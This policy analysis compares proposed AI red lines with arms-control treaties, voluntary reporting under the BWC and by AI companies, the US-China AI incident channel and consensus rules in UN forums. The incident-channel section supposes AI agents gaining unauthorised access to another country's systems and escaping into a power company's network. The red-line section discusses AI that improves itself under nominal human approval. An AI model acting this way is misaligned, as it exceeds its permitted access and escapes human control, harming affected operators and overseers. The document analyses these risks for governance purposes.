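| | Chemical weapons (CWC) | Blinding lasers (1995 protocol) | Self-copying or self-improving AI (IDAIS) | AI help with mass-destruction weapons (IDAIS) | AI control of nuclear launch (Global Call) |
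|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Member states, which must also bind people and companies | Member states | Nobody yet; the wording is about AI systems | Nobody yet; the wording is about AI systems | Nobody under the Call; in practice it concerns nuclear-armed states |
| Which act | Developing, making, acquiring, keeping, transferring, using | Using, transferring | Being able to copy or improve itself | Substantially increasing someone's ability to design weapons | Delegating launch authority or critical command decisions |
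| Which object | Toxic chemicals, their ingredients, munitions and equipment | Laser weapons | An AI system and its successors | Any AI system | AI in nuclear command systems |
| Purpose or capability | Any purpose the treaty does not permit | Designed to cause permanent blindness | Capability | Capability | Use, whatever the system's capability |
| Exceptions | Peaceful and protective uses, some military uses, law enforcement | Incidental blinding | Human approval and assistance | None stated | None stated |
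| Who judges | Executive Council and Conference | No body named | National regulators, with an international audit | National regulators, with an international audit | National regulators and a technical body, as suggestions |
| What follows | Steps leading up to the Security Council | Nothing specified | Loss of market access | Loss of market access | Penalties under national law, as a suggestion |

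The nuclear red line is the most like a treaty article. Only a nuclear-armed state could cross it, and the Global Call points out that the American and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 that humans must keep control of these weapons. But negotiators would still have to decide which decisions are "critical". A system that sorts satellite images and warns of incoming missiles doesn't launch weapons, but a president with ten minutes to respond may have to rely almost entirely on its warning.

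The red line on weapons of mass destruction goes further than the treaties it mentions. A BWC member may keep anthrax to develop a vaccine, but IDAIS makes no exception for a defence laboratory whose AI system could also help someone design a weapon. Focusing on capability makes sense because the developer of a general-purpose model may have peaceful aims while one of its millions of users does not. But a ban on capability alone would prohibit some legitimate research, so a treaty would need either exceptions or rules on who may have access.

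A binding treaty can have some of the same gaps as an AI red line. The protocol on blinding laser weapons, for example, doesn't specify who decides whether a state has broken it or what the penalty would be. But it defines the banned weapon far more precisely than AI red lines define what they ban.

### The red line on self-improvement

Both groups propose a ban on AI that improves itself, and the campaign's organisers made it their main demand in September 2026. The Beijing version places the ban on the "AI system". A treaty would instead have to oblige states to control developers, and probably also the companies that rent out computing power, since developers could use rented machines.

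The Beijing statement prohibits the ability to self-improve, so a developer would break the rule by creating a system that could improve itself, even if it never did. This helps inspectors, who can test a model for an ability but might have to catch actual self-improvement while it was happening. However, the result would depend on the test, because a model that fails on its own may succeed with better software tools or ten times as much computing.

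A treaty would also have to define the system "itself". IDAIS includes the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability, which prevents a developer from claiming that the successor is a different model. It does not settle whether two companies may let their models improve each other. The wording also sets no minimum amount of improvement. A model that rewrites some of its own code to run 2 per cent faster has improved itself, but few people would want a treaty to prohibit that. The Global Call limits its example to systems capable of "significantly improving themselves", but a treaty would need a measure of "significantly", just as the laser protocol has a measure of blindness.

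The exception for human approval could cause the most trouble. If a research director approves a three-month project in which AI agents choose the experiments, write the code and train the company's next model, a signature on the first day might satisfy the Global Call, which requires only "explicit human authorization". IDAIS also requires human assistance, but a company could argue that an engineer who restarts a crashed server is assisting. The CWC avoids this kind of loophole by listing the permitted purposes and requiring the quantities of toxic chemicals to match them.

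CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect object that companies now "set, measure, and judge their own limits". They want governments to use the companies' limits as the basis for a common threshold, with an independent authority to verify compliance and enforce the rules. This would settle who judges compliance, but not where the threshold should be. Losing market access would also be a weak penalty for a company that expected its self-improving system to put it far ahead of everyone else.

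Negotiators could fill many of these gaps by copying the CWC. They could write a broad ban on building systems that improve themselves without continuous human direction, and attach a list of tests and thresholds that a technical body would update. If the list became outdated, inspections would be less effective, but the forbidden work would still be illegal.

### Agreeing on a norm before a treaty

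Supporters of red lines can reply that an appeal is not meant to read like a treaty. CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, argued at the launch that if nations cannot agree on what to do with AI, they "must at least agree on what AI must never do", according to HOLO. The organisers also ask for what a treaty would need, namely a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent oversight body.

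The history of chemical and biological weapons supports AI red lines to some extent. In February 1918 the International Committee of the Red Cross appealed to the warring governments to give up poison gas, but the appeal had no legal force. Seven years later, states signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. It did not ban making or keeping them, it had no inspectors, and many members reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Yet it gave later negotiators a norm to build on, and both the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 refer to it.

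However, a norm without enforcement has limits. Italy had joined the protocol before it used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq had joined long before it used gas against Iran in the 1980s. UN experts confirmed the Iraqi attacks, but Iraq continued them. The protocol made it possible to call the attacks violations, which was useful, but it did not protect the victims. The full ban on biological weapons came 47 years after the protocol, and the one on chemical weapons came 68 years after it. The Global Call argues that AI is moving too fast to wait past 2026, so its supporters can't count on a norm that takes decades to mature.

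The Geneva Protocol was also a treaty from the start. The AI statements are closer to the Red Cross appeal, and their success depends on whether governments act on them. The Global Call presents red lines as the lowest common denominator among states, and reports that the same six kinds of risk came up independently at each of its workshops. People who attend a workshop on red lines are likely to favour them already, so this is weak evidence of governments' views. In Goldberg's interview *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation discusses why governments in the Global South see the risks differently from the few countries that lead in AI.

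The campaign also presents its historical examples more favourably than the record supports. The Global Call cites the BWC as proof that rivals can cooperate despite mutual distrust, but does not mention the Soviet programme that violated it. It also credits the UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning with establishing a "crucial global norm". The declaration is not binding, and the General Assembly adopted it by 84 votes to 34, a split similar to the one in November's vote on AI.

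### MIRI's draft agreement

Some AI safety researchers have not only made appeals but also drafted the articles of a treaty. In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Two of them, Aaron Scher and Peter Barnett, had worked on the 2024 studies of AI verification and of lessons from security treaties.

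The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would agree not to develop superintelligence by any means and to prevent anyone under their jurisdiction from doing so. Like the BWC and CWC, the draft states a broad ban first and makes states responsible for their companies. It then sets numerical limits that inspectors can check. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and requires developers to report runs above 10²². Groups of more than 16 advanced chips would have to be kept in monitored facilities. At the chip speeds assumed earlier, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a violator could not easily train a forbidden model while staying within the chip limit.

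Under the draft agreement, a technical body would verify compliance and could revise the thresholds as training methods improved. The draft provides for inspections of suspicious sites, much like the CWC's challenge inspections. It specifies who is bound, what they may not do and who checks compliance, which the red-line statements mostly leave to be decided later.

MIRI's draft agreement departs from treaty practice by restricting research. The BWC bans developing biological weapons but does not mention research. The draft would stop research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, since a better training method could make the limits on computing useless. This restriction follows from relying on thresholds, but it would be very hard to enforce. A few people can work out a new algorithm on ordinary computers, and many improvements useful for superintelligence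 would also make everyday AI cheaper. Scher and his co-authors believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They acknowledge that advances in AI could make it less effective and that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

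## Voluntary reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention and by AI developers

MIRI's treaty would require developers to report large training runs. For now, much of what outsiders know about frontier models comes from documents that companies choose to publish. BWC members have run a comparable system since 1987 and have learned where it fails.

### What the forms ask

In 1986 a review conference of the BWC agreed on confidence-building measures (CBMs), annual reports meant to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Experts worked out the details the following year and asked members to report on high-containment laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease, scientific publications and contacts between researchers. In 1991 members added biodefence programmes, national laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants to the list. In 2011 they dropped the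 form on contacts and made minor edits. They have changed nothing since, so the six remaining forms cover roughly the same subjects as they did in 1991.

Members should report by 15 April each year on the previous calendar year. A cover sheet lets them tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for each form. The 1986 conference called the measures "politically binding", but governments disagree about whether that obliges them to report or only invites them to.

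In August 2025, the head of the convention's small support unit told members that confidence-building measures (CBMs) are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification", according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2025). Unlike nuclear declarations, which IAEA inspectors can check, CBM reports are posted on a website for other governments to read if they choose.

### Participation since 2020

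Participation in the system has risen, so the common criticism that it is low is no longer fair. Fewer than half the members reported in any year before 2021. The total reached 106 in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). The 2024 total is about 60 per cent of the convention's 189 members as of August 2025. By the middle of that month, 102 reports had arrived for the 2025 round, 14 more than at the same point a year earlier. If as many reports arrived after that point as in 2024, the 2025 total would have been about 127.

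The number of members meeting the April deadline also rose, from 39 in 2020 to 67 in 2025, and the number that had never reported fell from 62 to 35. The support unit had run 55 training events since 2022 for officials from 145 member states, and nine countries sent their first report in 2025. A first report takes the most work because officials have to find out which ministries and laboratories hold the information. After that, they can update the previous year's answers.

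The annual totals make reporting look slightly more consistent than it is, because some countries report in some years but not others. Only 63 countries, a third of the convention's members, reported in each of the six years to 2025.

### What 53 specialists thought of the reports

For *BWC Confidence‐Building Measures* (2024), Shearer, Potter and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University asked 53 people who work with the convention how the reports are useful, in 37 interviews between May 2023 and January 2024. Thirty-eight of the people worked on or with national delegations, and 15 were independent experts. The researchers had invited more than 160 people and offices, so the sample probably leans towards those who care about the subject. They recorded opinions without judging whether they were right.

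Many interviewees doubted that the reports were complete. Governments choose what to include, and several interviewees thought they were unlikely to volunteer anything incriminating or anything not available elsewhere. Some gaps arise without any intent to deceive, because countries define "biodefence" differently and an overworked official may not know about a laboratory in another ministry. But other members can't easily distinguish these gaps from deliberate concealment, because there is no procedure for asking about them. Some interviewees wanted a friendly way to ask, and worried that anything resembling an audit would discourage countries from reporting.

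The forms are also outdated. They were designed to reveal highest-containment laboratories and large numbers of staff, but much dangerous research no longer needs either. Outbreak reports and scientific papers are available online within days, long before an annual form arrives.

The most worrying finding for AI governance is that the reports get little analysis. The support unit counts them but has neither the staff nor the mandate to study their contents. Members have to do that themselves, and even rich governments tend to look only at a few countries of interest. Reports may come in any of six languages. One interviewee recalled an estimate of about $1 million a year for professional translation, nearly half of the convention's annual budget at the time. The website now offers machine translation, but interviewees warned that small wording errors could matter when judging compliance.

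At a workshop in late 2024, the support unit polled the officials who prepare these reports. About 60 answered. Only 7 per cent, about four people, said they regularly read other countries' reports, while 34 per cent read them sometimes and the rest hardly ever or never did. Yet 77 per cent saw value in discussing the reports together. The poll was informal, and regular readers may be even rarer than it suggests, because the officials who came to Geneva were perhaps more engaged than most.

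Outsiders could help read the reports if governments made them public. Only 31 of the 104 reports on file for 2023 were public when Shearer and colleagues wrote. In 2025, 35 per cent were public. Several interviewees found the secrecy odd, because the same governments publish similar or more sensitive information under other agreements. Some countries may have chosen "restricted" years ago and never reconsidered it.

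Numerous delegations told the researchers that filling in the forms taught them about their own country's laboratories and laws, a benefit that does not depend on anyone reading the reports. This knowledge is useful to a health ministry but does not reassure neighbouring countries.

### The Soviet reports

The Soviet Union submitted reports from the first round in 1987, but they did not mention Biopreparat, the secret weapons programme that defectors later exposed. The form for declaring past weapons programmes did not yet exist.

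In 1992, after President Yeltsin had acknowledged the programme, Russia used that form to declare offensive work that had lasted from 1946 until March 1992. The United States complained for years afterwards that Russia's reports did not show whether it had dismantled everything. The form was therefore useful for recording Russia's admission, but the admission came only after others had exposed the programme.

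The Soviet case shows why participation and truth are separate problems. In 1987 the Soviet Union would have improved the participation figures, while dozens of countries with nothing to hide sent no report. A rough calculation shows what higher participation can achieve. When a member stays silent, an observer should multiply the odds that it is cheating by

share of cheats that stay silent ÷ share of honest members that stay silent

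Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a certain country has a secret programme, and that all cheats stay silent. If 60 per cent of honest members report, silence raises the estimate only to about 2.5 per cent. If 95 per cent report, silence raises it to about 17 per cent. Training small countries to fill in the forms therefore makes the remaining silence more informative, because more honest members report. But it does nothing against a cheat that files a false report. If cheats report as often as honest members, the observer learns nothing from silence at any level of participation.

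### Reporting by AI companies

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, stating the level at which it would consider severe risks intolerable and how it would stay below that level. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR counted 12 companies with published policies in 2025. That is 60 per cent of the signatories, the same as the share of BWC members that submitted reports in the record year.

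Each company sets its own thresholds, and no organisation rules on whether it has kept its promises. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the document describing the model and its safety tests several weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google maintained that it had honoured them, and the dispute went no further.

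A second arrangement grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process, which produced a code of conduct for developers in 2023. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has invited companies to answer a questionnaire about how they apply the code. It does not audit the answers, but it publishes all of them, whereas most BWC reports are not public. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, ranging from OpenAI and Google to Japanese telecoms operators. A participation rate cannot be calculated, because any developer may answer and nobody has listed those that should.

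The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores large AI developers on 100 questions about matters such as training data, computing power and the effects of their models. Companies can submit a report, and the researchers use public documents to score those that don't. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025, partly because the questions were harder and the set of companies was different. Scores varied widely between companies, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. Companies with low scores face no penalty beyond bad publicity.

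In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues looked for public evidence that 16 companies were keeping to the Biden White House's 2023 voluntary commitments on AI. The average company earned about half the available points, and 11 earned none for protecting their model weights. The scores for protecting weights may be too harsh, because a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it. But without public evidence, outsiders could not tell which companies were protecting their weights well.

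The newest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", which is fairly close to the "politically binding" of 1986. No court can enforce the accord, and at two months old it is too new to have a record of compliance.

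| Arrangement | Who reports | Share that does | Who checks | What silence costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWC confidence-building measures | Member states, every year | About 60% in 2024 | Nobody; other members may read the reports | Nothing formal |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Companies that signed | 12 of 20 had a policy in 2025 | Nobody with authority; METR and others compare policies | Criticism |
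| Hiroshima reporting framework | Any developer that volunteers | 20 organisations in the first round; no list of who should | Nobody; the OECD publishes the answers | Nothing |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Large developers, or researchers on their behalf | 13 companies scored in 2025 | University researchers | A low public score |
| White House accord, 2026 | Six companies that signed | No record yet | An external auditor | No legal penalty |

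The auditor is the only feature of the accord that the BWC system has never had. Its usefulness will depend on what auditors are allowed to see and who reads their findings. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI can test some of the companies' claims, but on terms the companies agreed to.

### Where the comparison with states breaks down

The BWC figures are not a reliable forecast for AI, because governments and AI developers have different reasons for not reporting. For many governments the problem is staff. Of the officials polled in 2024, 42 per cent had worked on the reports for only one or two years, a third needed more than two weeks to prepare one, and about half wanted more guidance. Many had no legal power to demand information from other ministries. CBW Events reported that delegates brought up the burden on smaller states again in the August 2025 debate.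 Japan has encouraged such countries to begin with a single form and add the others over the years.

A company that can spend billions of dollars on computing can write a safety report without a training workshop. When it omits information, the omission is usually deliberate, since details of training data may invite lawsuits and details of computing or methods may help competitors. The measures that raised BWC participation would therefore achieve little with AI companies. It is sensible to accept a partial first report from a small health ministry, but a frontier laboratory would have little excuse for submitting one.

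Commercial motives can also distort what companies do publish. In April 2025 Meta advertised that its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked high on a popular comparison site, but the version it had entered was not the one it released. Meta had mentioned this in the small print. This was far less serious than hiding a weapons programme, but in both cases the report doesn't describe what its readers need to know about.

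AI reporting has better prospects than reporting under the convention, for two reasons. First, journalists, rivals, customers and university researchers read a new model's safety documents within hours, and some of them are good at spotting what is missing. Second, the group of leading developers is small, so if five of six publish their test results, everyone notices that the sixth has not. By the calculation above, a failure to report is most informative when nearly every honest party reports, and that is far easier to arrange among six companies than among 189 states.

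But a small group also makes percentages misleading. A country without a high-containment laboratory adds as much to the BWC total as the United States does. Likewise, if 19 minor developers answered the OECD's questionnaire and the one with the most capable model did not, the participation rate would be 95 per cent. For AI, a more useful measure would be the share of the most capable models that have a published safety assessment.

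The largest difference is that governments can compel companies to report. No authority can make a BWC member report, and the attempt to create legal duties to declare failed with the protocol in 2001. A legislature can turn a company's promise into law within a year or two, as California has done with part of the Seoul commitments. Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. That is a small sum for the richest companies, but the BWC still has no penalty for failing to report after nearly forty years of voluntary reporting.

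The BWC is a useful warning about what happens when reports go unread and unchecked, but it is weak evidence that voluntary reporting by companies must fail because too few take part. Shearer and colleagues describe a circle in which few people use the reports, so governments see little point in writing them, and the thin reports that result give people even less reason to read them. An AI reporting scheme could avoid this by paying analysts from the start to read the reports, compare them with other evidence and send questions back.

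### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

States may also report to each other on AI. At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Only the American side calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.

War on the Rocks (2026) treats both as confidence-building measures, because they limit nothing and have no verification or enforcement. That seems right, although they resemble the Cold War hotline more than the BWC's annual forms. The hotline had some successes, as when Washington used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation in Moscow. It later led to permanent risk-reduction centres, whose role the two governments extended to cyber crises in 2013. In 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn President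 Putin about interference in the American election. But such arrangements are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information on its armed forces under the Vienna Document, the European agreement on military transparency.

An incident channel needs a definition of an incident, but the September announcements contained none. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. He also asks who would staff each end of the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country should trigger a notice, while Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental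 attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce many more messages, including some about incidents that did no damage.

Triolo also pointed out that neither government can notify the other of incidents it doesn't know about. Both would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. If that reporting is slow or incomplete, notifications between the governments will be too. BWC officials described the same gap when they said they lacked the authority to collect information at home. California's law partly fills this gap, but its reports go to a state agency rather than the federal government.

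A government may also not believe what it is told over the channel. Suppose American AI agents accidentally break into a Chinese power company's network, and Washington uses the channel to say it was an accident. A government that had ordered a deliberate attack would send the same message. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, whom The Straits Times also quotes, thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction but finds it unclear how either side would assure the other that no attack was under way. To be convincing, Washington might have to hand over logs showing how the agents escaped, and those could reveal much about an American company's systems. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how the two sides protect such information.

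*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, proposes a stricter agenda than most American suggestions. It would have the Chinese and American governments agree on what counts as a major risk, which events they must report, how quickly, and what information they must share. It also proposes consequences for a side that fails to report, which no confidence-building measure under the BWC has had.

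The US and Chinese governments held a first exchange on AI in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House said the next would take place by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun and the two sides were establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release.

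Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. An unwritten promise is weaker even than a BWC form because the two sides may remember it differently.

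The formal dialogue had not yet taken place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News, gave the dialogue's date as 27 November. Three days before that, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on the Chinese news site Caixin, appeared with a caption that still described the meeting as due that month. Abiri wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system. Preparations for the dialogue were made through the trade negotiations. This link gives the dialogue senior attention, because Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead both, but it also means that a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt the talks on AI accidents.

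## Consensus rules and the choice of negotiating forum

The United States and China can open an AI incident channel as soon as they agree on one. The 189 members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) decide by consensus, without a vote, so a text passes only if no participating state objects. A government that dislikes the text can let it through by staying silent.

Agreement is harder to reach under this rule when more states take part. If each state had a 1 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance that none of n states objects would be 0.99ⁿ, which is 98 per cent for two states, 28 per cent for 128 and 15 per cent for 189. Real governments watch one another, and small ones seldom block a text alone, so the odds in a large forum are probably better than this.

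### The BWC Working Group

The BWC's members created their Working Group in December 2022, in the first year of Russia's full-scale war against Ukraine. The United States accepted the final document without some of the improvements it had proposed, according to an American statement in EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*. The group's mandate, which the United Nations quotes, covers "possible legally-binding measures". Its seven topics are technical cooperation, advances in science, confidence-building, compliance and verification, national laws, help for a member under attack, and the convention's organisation and finances.

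The chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, keeps a single draft report and marks the status of each passage by colour. Disputed proposals stand in square brackets, as they did in the protocol talks. A passage turns yellow when delegates accept it in informal consultations and green when they confirm it in a formal meeting. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that even green text is only provisionally agreed, and that no state has to stand by anything it accepted if members do not adopt the whole report.

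When the group met in Geneva on 17 August 2026, Meyer hoped to turn the yellow text green quickly. A delegation objected to the first yellow paragraph, and objections to others followed. Meyer asked several delegations how they could accept wording in informal talks and then refuse it in the formal meeting. He ended the first day early and told everybody to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious.

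Under a consensus rule, delegations have reason to hold back concessions until they know what the others will give, because a state that concedes a point early cannot trade it for something later. Delegates from several regions told Guthrie that the next concessions had to come from somebody else.

In recent sessions, Iran and Russia had objected to a draft whose general direction the vast majority supported. A week before the August session, ministers from the two countries agreed to cooperate more fully in international forums and mentioned the BWC by name. In February, more than three years after the group was created, Russia had described the group's discussions as merely a "first reading" of the text. Meyer firmly rejected this description, according to CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026).

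The United States also held up particular passages. It questioned references to legally binding verification, proposed deleting a sentence about biosecurity guidelines named after the Chinese city of Tianjin, and was the only country to refuse a compromise on the geographical and gender balance of scientific experts. It also opposed letting anyone other than member states pay into a fund for technical assistance. The Netherlands replied that it probably would not contribute if the European Union could not.

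Meyer set aside the most divisive subjects, including economic sanctions and the use of consensus, so that other work could continue. The group plans to create new bodies, including one to review relevant science, and members disagree about whether those bodies should also decide by consensus. If they do, a state that had finally agreed to a scientific review could still stop it from deciding anything. For this reason, a paragraph on choosing the science body's officers still contains brackets, which mark text not yet agreed.

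From the third day, most of the work moved into small closed groups that met in parallel. Some delegations had only one person in Geneva and privately admitted that they couldn't follow everything. Smaller delegations may therefore not know when to use their right to object, even though all members have the same right.

By the end of August, 93.5 per cent of the text was green or yellow, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). This figure measures how many words members have agreed on, and it can overstate how close they are to success because the remaining text includes disputes that have lasted for decades. It is also a poor guide to how much the August session achieved, because Meyer's figure of 90.6 per cent on the second morning counted only the green text.

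Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August that he remained optimistic, but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding" and members would be back where they stood in 2021. Guthrie reports that individual delegates are already asking whether another forum would serve better. Guthrie suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which has no clause on peaceful exchange for members to bargain over. The group's last session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, and the annual meeting of all BWC members follows on 14–16 December. Negotiators often make their final concessions only just before a deadline, so August's slow pace is weak evidence of the outcome in December.

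### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Meyer also represents Brazil in the talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 members also decide by consensus. They agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995 and have not banned another type of weapon since.

At their 2023 annual meeting, CCW members asked an expert group to formulate, "by consensus", elements of an instrument, without deciding beforehand what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). The consensus rule therefore applied to the preparatory work as well as to any later treaty. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* reports that Russia objected to observers taking part in the same meeting, and that members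 had to hold all of it informally.

The experts argued over how a consensus rule affects the quality of a text. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, Austria warned that a poor definition of autonomous weapons, adopted only for the sake of consensus, could damage the discussion "for decades or even centuries", and the United States answered that the group could achieve both quality and consensus. The group adopted its report by consensus in early September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the report "significantly watered down" but says that a record number of states supported negotiations on binding rules.

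Those states had their chance at the CCW review conference, which opened on 16 November. Brazil and six other countries had proposed that members start negotiating. On the first day Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand, but the session had to adjourn, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

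*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. After arguing through the last night over a handful of words, members agreed on 21 November to spend two more years developing rules that may or may not be binding. They will again have to work by consensus, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian. Washington had wanted five years for non-binding guidelines, so the shorter timetable was at least a small gain for the countries seeking binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Meyer as saying afterwards, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy."

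It is hard to establish which other countries opposed binding rules. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) lists France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, but Antena 3 places both among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. A vote would have shown where each country stood, whereas under consensus a government with doubts can let Russia object and never state its own position. Antena 3 also reports that China and Iran supported a new protocol or were open to one, so Iran's objections in the BWC talks do not mean that it opposes every agreement.

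### What a vote can and cannot settle

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members and takes most decisions by a simple majority of those present and voting. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and either could have blocked the finding under a consensus rule.

In June 2018, the OPCW's members used their right to vote to give its staff the power to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The measure passed by 82 votes to 24, well above the required two-thirds majority. Russia, which had opposed the change, stayed in the organisation but refused to recognise the new investigation team or cooperate with it.

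Members may also have a right to vote and never use it. The rules for NPT review conferences permit a two-thirds vote on matters of substance once efforts at consensus have failed. Members have always chosen to end the conference without a final document instead, probably because a document that the nuclear-weapon states had voted against would not change what those states did.

Supporters of a new treaty can take the text to a different forum if a state blocks consensus. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, spent more than two years negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. India blocked the text in August 1996. It wanted a timetable for nuclear disarmament, and it objected to a clause that made India's ratification a condition for the treaty to take effect. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes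 to 3.

India could no longer block the treaty's adoption, but the disputed clause remained. The ban takes effect only once 44 listed states with nuclear technology have ratified it, so each of them still has, in effect, a veto. Nine have not ratified, including the United States, China, Russia and India, and thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. The effort was still worthwhile, since the treaty's organisation built a worldwide network of sensors, and in the 25 years after 1998 only North Korea announced a nuclear test.

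### Treaties without the major powers

Governments can also conclude a treaty without the objectors. In October 1996 Canada, frustrated with weak CCW rules on landmines, invited willing states to return to Ottawa a year later and sign a complete ban. The drafting conference could decide by a two-thirds vote, so the United States could not insist on an exception for its mines in Korea. It withdrew, and 122 states signed in December 1997. Russia, China and India did not join either.

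The ban still influenced some countries outside the treaty. The United States gradually stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stocks, as WGCU notes, although it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. But the absence of major powers also weakened the treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined.

States used the same approach for cluster munitions in 2008 and for nuclear weapons in 2017. A UN conference adopted the nuclear ban by 122 votes to 1, but no nuclear-armed state took part in the talks and none has joined the treaty.

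Campaigners want to use this approach for autonomous weapons. In a General Assembly committee in 2025, 156 states supported a resolution on the subject, and Stop Killer Robots has asked governments to begin negotiations "with all those who are willing to do so". Diplomats were already warning in 2021 that a ban would be of little use if the only countries to join were ones that don't make such weapons, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021).

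How far that warning applies depends on what a treaty is for. A country that clears its own minefields saves lives there whether or not China does the same. But if countries agree to limit frontier AI, a single country outside the agreement could still build the system that the others had agreed not to build. A treaty among willing states could still protect people from some uses of AI, such as surveillance by their own governments, but it would offer much less protection from a dangerous model trained in a country that had not joined.

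### The case for consensus

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence for negotiating by consensus. The Conference on Disarmament took more than a decade to negotiate it, under the same rule that later let India block the test ban. But all five permanent members of the Security Council joined. The United States and Russia, which had the largest declared stocks of chemical weapons, destroyed them under international inspection. A treaty drafted without either country could not have achieved this.

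Consensus also protects states from rules that place no burden on the majority. Very few countries train frontier models. If the UN's 193 members could impose limits by a two-thirds vote, more than a hundred governments with no frontier developer of their own could restrict the industries of two or three countries. Those countries would probably refuse to join. With a veto, they have less to fear from taking part, and if they accept the result, they can't easily claim later that others imposed it.

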